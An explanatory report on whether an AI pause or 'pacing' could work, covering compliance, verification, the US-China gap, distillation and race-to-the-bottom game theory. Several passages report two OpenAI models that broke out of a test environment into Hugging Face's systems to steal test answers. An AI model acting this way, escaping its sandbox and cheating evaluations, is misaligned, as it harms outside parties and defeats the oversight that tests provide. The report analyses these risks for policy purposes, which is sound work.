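# Can an AI pause work if some developers ignore it? Compliance, enforcement and incentives

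## What is an AI pause, and whom would it have to bind?

An AI pause is a halt to training, internally using or releasing AI models above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. The best-known proposal is an open letter from March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, but the companies carried on. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies were themselves asking for "pacing", which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. Supporters of either idea want time for safety research, testing and law to catch up with the technology. A common objection is that careless developers would carry on while careful ones stopped, and would end up in the lead. The strength of that objection depends on what has to stop, who orders it, and who else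 has to stop.

### The stages a pause could stop

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds models at or near the highest current level of capability. To do this it needs compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. The developer fills data centres with specialised chips and uses them for a training run that lasts weeks or months. During the run, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer also does a great deal of other work around the run, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results).

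The next stage is internal use, when staff test the finished model and use it for the company's own work, which now includes building the next model. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Using AI systems to build more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that the fully autonomous version had not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

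Public release comes last, sometimes long after training. OpenAI waited six months between training its model GPT-4 and releasing it, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

A pause could act at any of these points. A government could restrict the supply of chips, or a rule could forbid training runs above a certain size, the internal use of new models, or their release. A rule on release would restrict the least. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, does not count longer holds before release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies in the meantime. Models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,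 and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releases would not have covered it.

### Four ways to impose one

One company can pause without anyone's permission. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in the winter of 2026, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). But a pause achieves little if nobody follows. Anthropic's own assessment was that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is.

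Several companies can agree to pause together. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. Such an agreement covers only the companies that join it, and competitors who jointly hold back their products may violate antitrust law.

A national law binds every developer in the country, willing or not, but it doesn't bind developers abroad. US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Governments can stop a model. Nolan recounts that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. But those models already existed, and it is harder to stop a training run that nobody outside the company has seen.

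The last of the four, an international agreement, is the hardest to reach and the only one that could cover everybody. According to Anthropic, several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company cited the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that such checking is possible in principle, but noted that regimes of that sort took decades to build.

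### The letter of March 2023

In its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, while policymakers worked on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm.

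*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days after the letter, explained that the institute was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or for anyone to withdraw a product already on the market. It suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of "more powerful". It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance work the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute therefore offered reassurance about rivals only for a short pause, although its goals required a long one, or at least several more steps after a short one.

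Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The companies with the most work to pause were less supportive. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this described the company's plans and did not commit it to a pause. His statement also shows a weakness in the request, since a company between two large training runs could have kept to a six-month training pause with little change to its plans.

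Nobody paused, and six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI?* (2023) likened the letter to a starting gun, citing among other things Amazon's decision to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Axios credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable and adding to the pressure for regulation. By then Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, was talking about "slowing down" AI. In 2025 the institute made a stronger demand, calling for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and strong public support for doing so.

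### From pausing to pacing

In a June 2026 publication, Anthropic revived the idea from inside the industry. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

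A week after the Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause."

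The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a rough tally showing that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

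In 2023, the institute wanted a stop first, with rules and regulators to follow during it. The employees wanted the tools to come first and left open whether anybody would ever use them. That made their statement much easier to sign, so the 1,200 signatures are evidence of worry rather than of willingness to stop.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of agents might do if it were equally misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developers intended. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time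 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra time would have been wasted.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
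2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step covers several possible agreements, some harder to reach than others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He considered an agreement to substantially limit the overall rate of development, or even pause it, the least likely.

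Amodei does not ask for a halt to training or technical progress. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, described the slowdown he had in mind as temporary, with progress still much faster than it is today (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that reading, a company could fully comply with a pacing agreement and still improve its models faster than it did in 2026.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up that also sketched legislation. Lifland (2026) disagreed on both counts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. It therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as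 possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

Calling a pause infeasible is a different objection from calling it undesirable. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Someone who answers yes objects only to other people's non-compliance, so better enforcement could in principle win them over. It would not win over someone who thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay or that careful building is safe enough, because they would oppose even a pause that everybody obeyed.

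### Who would have to obey

A pause would first have to bind the leading American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay the day it came out, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

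ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are some six to seven months behind American ones, which is close enough to matter for a pause. Amodei treats this lead, the time Chinese developers would need to reach current American capability, as the limit on how long democracies could slow down on their own. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of heart in China.

Publishers of open-weight models pose a different problem because they release a model's trained parameters, which anyone can then run or modify. A pause could stop them from releasing new models, but it could not recall copies already released. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes such models as pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

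A pause would also have to bind states, because they would have to write and enforce the rules and they want the technology for themselves. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

Arguments about whether these groups would obey a pause often use four terms. Compliance means following the rules. Verification means having an outside party check that a developer or state is following them. Enforcement means penalizing those who break them. Free riding means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides without exercising any.

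Verification may achieve little without enforcement, because an evaluator can discover that a company has broken its word, but someone else has to act on the finding. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

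A voluntary pause also has a selection problem. The developers who most need restraining are the least likely to join, because the ones who join are those who are already worried. Every month that the participants hold back makes continuing more attractive to the rest.

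## Would a pause put the least careful developers in front?

The most common argument against pausing builds on this selection problem: if only careful developers stop, careless ones will take the lead. This displacement argument has four premises:

1. Careful developers would obey a pause even if nobody enforced it.
2. Careless developers would not.
3. The pause would last long enough to change who leads.
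4. Who leads affects how safe the outcome is.

If premise 1 is false, there is no pause, so nobody falls behind. If premise 2 is false, everybody stops. If premise 3 is false, the careful developers gain time and keep their lead, and if premise 4 is false, losing the lead does no harm. Even if all four are true, a pause could still be worthwhile, because developers might do enough safety work during it to outweigh the damage.

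The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten review of an online debate among people who already thought AI was dangerous. He wrote that the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced one hurts them and gains nothing. The same goes for countries. If America pauses and China doesn't, America ends up where it started, except that China has caught up.

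In Alexander's version, the careless developers carry on at their old speed. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in that debate, expected a pause to speed them up. She predicted that illegal labs would start up inside the pausing countries and rent hardware abroad, that the least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for labs elsewhere, and that governments outside the pause would spend heavily to get ahead.

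### Who would stop and who would carry on

The 2023 letter is evidence against premise 1, since the careful companies ignored it along with everyone else. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks fits the premise better, but six weeks is too short to change who leads.

Pause advocates reply that they want an enforced pause, not a voluntary one. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that China also signs, according to its FAQ, which Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He adds that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. On this view, the displacement argument counts only against voluntary pauses, because a binding rule would also apply to developers who wouldn't have volunteered.

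Belrose replied that advocates should defend the pause governments would actually adopt, which may differ greatly from the one advocates want. She expected a pause in one or more Western countries rather than a global one, because any government could gain a lot by refusing to sign a treaty, or by signing it and cheating. She also expected legal labs to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model.

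Within a single country, the advocates have the stronger argument. If a national law has real penalties, a careless American company can't overtake a careful one just by ignoring the law. Belrose's point still holds across borders, so the answer depends on how far behind foreign developers are.

### How long a pause the lead allows

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and pauses for *T* months. If the follower keeps up its usual pace, the lead shrinks to *L* − *T* months.

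The follower may not be able to keep up that pace, however. Part of its progress may come from the leader's newest models, for example because it trains on their answers. Call that share *d*. When the leader stops producing better models, the follower loses this part of its progress and advances by only (1 − *d*)*T* months. The remaining lead is therefore:

*L* − (1 − *d*)*T*

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is six months ahead and pauses for eight months. If *d* is 0, none of the follower's progress depends on the leader, so the follower makes eight months of progress and ends up two months ahead. If *d* is 0.5, the follower makes only four months of progress and the leader stays two months ahead. The leader can pause for up to *L*/(1 − *d*) months without falling behind, which is six months in the first case and twelve in the second.

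Those times would be shorter if Belrose's prediction is right. If new money and staff made the follower work one and a half times as fast, it would make six months of progress in the second case instead of four, and would catch up.

The formula also treats *d* as constant, which it probably isn't. In a pause on training, the leader's existing models stay on sale, and the follower can keep learning from them until it matches them. A follower that depends heavily on the leader would therefore close much of the gap at nearly its normal speed, then slow down when it was about to overtake.

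Alexander described a "surgical pause", a plan that uses this kind of arithmetic. The leader waits until dangerous AI is close, then pauses for nearly as long as its lead to do safety research. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years. But he pointed out that nobody may know how large the lead is or when dangerous AI is close.

### How far behind the followers are

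Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

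The gap seemed to narrow over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks such as hacking, it matched an American model only four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

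Then in July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a widely watched coding leaderboard but did not erase the American lead for long, if at all. American policymakers had been counting on a lead of six to twelve months, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that it might have collapsed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released newer models. Even in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found it well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

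The autumn estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's new model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). A month later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap, then three to six months, might grow to about nine. On the Artificial Analysis index at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. A difference in points depends heavily on the test and doesn't convert neatly into months, so the estimates in months are more useful for judging a pause.

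All these comparisons cover only released models. In *GLM-5.3*, an August post in his AI research newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thought it very likely that the American companies had far better models in-house. If he is right, their true lead is longer than the public one, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

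With a lead of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average, the leader could pause for six months and stay in front even if *d* were zero. It would stay in front after a one-year pause only if *d* were above 0.42, and after a five-year pause only if *d* were above 0.88. Premise 3 is therefore weak against a short pause but strong against the many years of slowdown that some advocates want, unless the followers depend on the leader for nearly everything.

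### How much the followers owe to distillation

The best-documented form of dependence is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

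Distillation is often legitimate. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that the big AI companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. American companies object when competitors get round access restrictions to distil their models. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

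On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

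American officials had already raised the matter in July at a meeting in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. Moonshot said the same month that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

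The volume of copying shows that the Chinese companies found American models' answers useful, but not what share of their progress came from those answers, which is what *d* measures. Better evidence comes from what happened when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of the new safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

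So *d* is probably above zero, but these reports can't establish how large it is. They rest on anonymous sources, and Moonshot was able to switch to other American models, so a crackdown by two companies removes only part of the supply. A pause by all the American frontier developers would be a harsher test.

Lambert doubts that distillation is the major reason for the small gap, which he credits mainly to skill and quick release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with much more training in which the model practises tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for success. Lambert pointed out that a company can't copy those environments, or the machinery that runs them, by collecting a competitor's answers. He also says American data companies have been selling to Chinese labs, which would be another form of dependence, though he considers its scale very uncertain.

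*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, draws the hopeful conclusion that if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, the United States could slow AI development worldwide by slowing its own, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and says the argument needs a measure of how much of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models, which nobody has measured well.

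American companies would like to stop distillation altogether. Anthropic wrote in a policy paper that ending both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would allow a much longer pause, though probably not as long as the lead alone suggests. The measures that raise *L* also lower *d*, because a follower that has already learned to do without American models' answers loses nothing when the leader stops producing new answers.

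### Could a follower push past the frontier?

Some supporters of a slowdown argue that followers couldn't take the lead even if the leader paused. Followers can catch up by reproducing what already exists, but to go further they would have to find out what works. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Followers also have less compute. Reuters' sources said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. The blogger Alberto thought in September that China was too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead.

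Opponents reply that nobody has tested whether Chinese developers would take the lead if the frontier stopped moving. They have never held the frontier on Epoch AI's index, but it kept advancing throughout those years. They also develop new methods of their own. *America First* credits them with several techniques that have become central to American models, and Lambert thinks Z.ai probably uses its compute far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. A follower that reached today's American level could also use its models to speed up its own research, as American companies do now.

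The reply seems right about a long pause. Less compute and fewer borrowed answers would slow a follower down, but over several years it can still pass a leader that isn't moving.

### Does it matter who leads?

Some evidence supports premise 4. When CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, it refused none. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but still much more often than the American models. Z.ai's models are also open-weight, so anyone who runs a copy can remove the safeguards. If a developer that releases its weights took the lead, the most capable model in the world might be free to download.

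Whether a developer is Chinese is still a poor guide to whether it is careless. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, planned to give GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing it, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

Many pause advocates have a more basic objection to the premise, which is that an unsafe system is dangerous whoever builds it. If no developer knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, the leading developer's good intentions offer very little protection. CAISI's tests don't settle this, because they measure whether a model helps people who ask for something harmful, which is a different kind of failure from a loss of control.

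Opponents of a pause can answer that a careful leader is more likely to notice warning signs and stop. Its lead also gives it time to stop, which a careful company in second place doesn't have.

Another example shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a careful developer is in front, and only the leader's system could cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 40% with a careless leader and 20% with a careful one, falling to 10% if the careful leader first gets a pause for safety work. If the pause has a probability *q* of putting a careless developer in front, the risk with a pause is 10% + 30% × *q*. This is lower than the 20% risk without a pause as long as *q* is below one third.

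Now suppose care achieves nothing without the extra time, so a careful leader that doesn't pause also has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The pause then lowers the risk for any *q* below one. Someone who holds this view can accept every estimate of the gap with China and still want to pause.

David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the 2023 debate, came to a similar conclusion afterwards. Alexander quotes him as saying that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values. People who were optimistic about controlling AI opposed a pause.

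### When only some developers stop

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.) He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because it might produce only a partial one. If only some countries stopped, researchers might move to others. Rules full of loopholes might work like an honour system, so that the people most worried about the risks dropped out of AI development and the least worried raced ahead. A partial pause might also end in a sudden jump in progress.

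Karnofsky compared two versions of a US pause. In the first, the United States passes a law, with broad public support, that bans training runs larger than the biggest so far. It intends to keep the law until there is a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even if enforcement at home started out fairly weak and there was no sign yet of enforcement abroad. In the second, a president imposes the pause through patchily enforced executive orders that the next administration will probably overturn. He thought this would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgement.

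The displacement argument applies to the first version, which binds one country and leaves the rest free. Karnofsky favoured it anyway because such a law would strongly signal how serious the danger was, and he hoped that progress on international enforcement would follow. The lead calculation omits this effect. In the example with a six-month lead, an eight-month pause and *d* at zero, the leader falls two months behind. If its decision to pause persuades the follower's government to join after three months, the follower makes only three months of progress and the leader is still three months ahead.

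## When does cutting safety pay, even if everyone ends up worse off?

Even a developer that takes the danger seriously may cut safety work, because it expects its rivals to cut theirs and doesn't want to lose to them. The displacement argument leaves out this possibility because it divides developers into careful and careless ones. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when expecting rivals to cut safety work makes every developer race.

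### Two kinds of race

Suppose two AI companies each own a business worth 60, and whichever leads the market gains another 80. If both hold back, each has an even chance of leading and an expected value of 60 + 40 = 100. A company that races, skipping safety work to go faster, is certain to lead if its rival holds back. But each company that races has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both.

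A company that races alone can therefore expect 80% of 140, which is 112, and its rival can expect 80% of 60, which is 48. When both race, they survive only if neither causes a disaster. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so each can expect 64. In the table, company A's payoff comes first.

| Risk of 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 48, 112 |
| **A races** | 112, 48 | 64, 64 |

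A earns more by racing whatever B does. It gets 112 instead of 100 if B holds back, and 64 instead of 48 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 64 each, although they could have had 100 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still earns more by racing.

Now raise the risk from 20% to 30% and leave everything else alone.

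| Risk of 30% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 42, 98 |
| **A races** | 98, 42 | 49, 49 |

A company still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to hold back if its rival does, which makes this an assurance game. With these numbers, each company will hold back if it is at least 78% confident that the other will. At a risk of 35%, it would need to be only 27% confident, and at any risk above 40%, it would do best to hold back whatever its rival did.

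Stopping a race in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for instance with a legal penalty for racing. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival is holding back may be enough.

Which game the companies are in depends on how much of the risk they bear themselves. Suppose the risk is 30%, but half of all disasters harm only the public. Each company then counts a risk of 15%. Racing alone has a payoff of 119, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma again, even though racing is as dangerous as before.

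### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds speed to this picture by modelling a race. Developers need *W* rounds of work to win a prize *B*, and two who finish together split it. Developers also share a smaller income *b* in each round. A safe developer pays a cost *c* per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

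If the prize is very large and the race is short, *b* and *c* hardly matter. Two safe developers then each earn half the prize over *W* rounds, or *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize but reach it *s* times as fast, if no disaster strikes. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize at that speed, and the rival gets almost nothing. With *B*/2*W* as the unit, a developer's payoffs are:

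| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Everyone does better safe than unsafe if 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), which means that:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

To predict what developers would actually do, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better. Imagine that half of all developers are safe and half unsafe, and that each meets both types equally often. A safe developer averages (1 + 0)/2. An unsafe one averages (2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*))/2, or 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2. Unsafe conduct has the advantage, and spreads, if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means that:

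*p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Harmful racing occurs at risks between them, where unsafe conduct spreads even though all developers would be better off safe. At a risk of 60%, for example, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.6 each, but an unsafe developer competing against a safe one earns 1.2. When Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers, unsafe conduct took over at a risk of 60% and safe conduct at 90%.

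Both of the earlier games occur inside this band. If its rival is safe, a developer does better by racing than by being safe too, until 2*s*(1 − *p*) falls to 1 at a risk of 67%. So from 33% to 67%, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, they are in an assurance game and could settle on safety if they trusted each other, but being the only safe developer puts one at such a disadvantage that racing spreads anyway.

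Even a small gain in speed can give developers a reason to cut safety when doing so leaves everyone worse off. If cutting safety makes a developer only 10% faster, the harmful band runs from 9% to 70%, because the winner still takes everything. If it makes a developer three times as fast, the band runs from 67% to 89%. The top of the band rises with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. With five developers and *s* at 1.5, it reaches 94%.

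Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster hits its safe rival too. In a short race, this moved neither threshold, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy. In the two-company example, the loser kept a business worth 60, so it had a reason to fear the disaster. Restraint should therefore be easier in a market where coming second is still worth a lot.

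Below 33%, in what the paper calls the innovation zone, developers do better if they all take the risk, because the gain in speed outweighs it. Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety there would lower welfare, by which they mean the developers' average payoff, excluding effects on anyone else.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe developers change their rivals' speed. They can sanction an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Or they can reward a safe rival by speeding it up, by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way, the developer that acts gives up some of its own speed.

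If a sanction is strong enough to stop the unsafe developer completely, sanctioning beats unsafe conduct across the whole harmful band, even when it slows the safe developer just as much. Neither developer then finishes the race. But sanctions that greatly slow the unsafe developer and barely slow the safe one also suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, where it would have benefited the developers as a group.

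Rewards don't have this side effect, but they help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and a reward adds 3 to a safe rival's speed while reducing the giver's by 1.5. Developers who give such rewards then win out over unsafe ones at any risk above 44%, rather than only above 78%. That is a very generous reward, since it makes the rival four times as fast. Rewards also invite free riding. Developers who accept them but give none do better than those who give them, so few keep giving. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that sanctions are the stronger one when the risk is known to be high.

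A third option is to punish only broken promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han's group let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, with sanctions for signatories who broke it. This led to good outcomes in every short race they modelled. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compared the results. Sanctions on all unsafe conduct reduced it where it was harmful, but suppressed innovation where risk was low. Sanctions on pledge-breakers alone substantially reduced harmful unsafe conduct without suppressing low-risk innovation, because developers who saw no need for restraint didn't sign.

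Han's general work on commitments suggests why this could restrain some developers even though the most reckless wouldn't sign either. Developers who make agreements cooperate with each other, while those who stay outside race against each other and do badly. That works if developers meet many rivals and copy the successful ones. It is less reassuring in a single race between a handful of companies, where one non-signatory could win before anybody has learned from its example. The result also depends on broken promises actually being punished, so it doesn't support pledges without penalties.

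### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how risk-taking depends on the number of competitors and what they know. In its model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

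Chance assigns each team a capability between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model also has a measure of enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With the maximum capability at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
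|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because a team's low safety can harm it only if it wins. With four rivals instead of one, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

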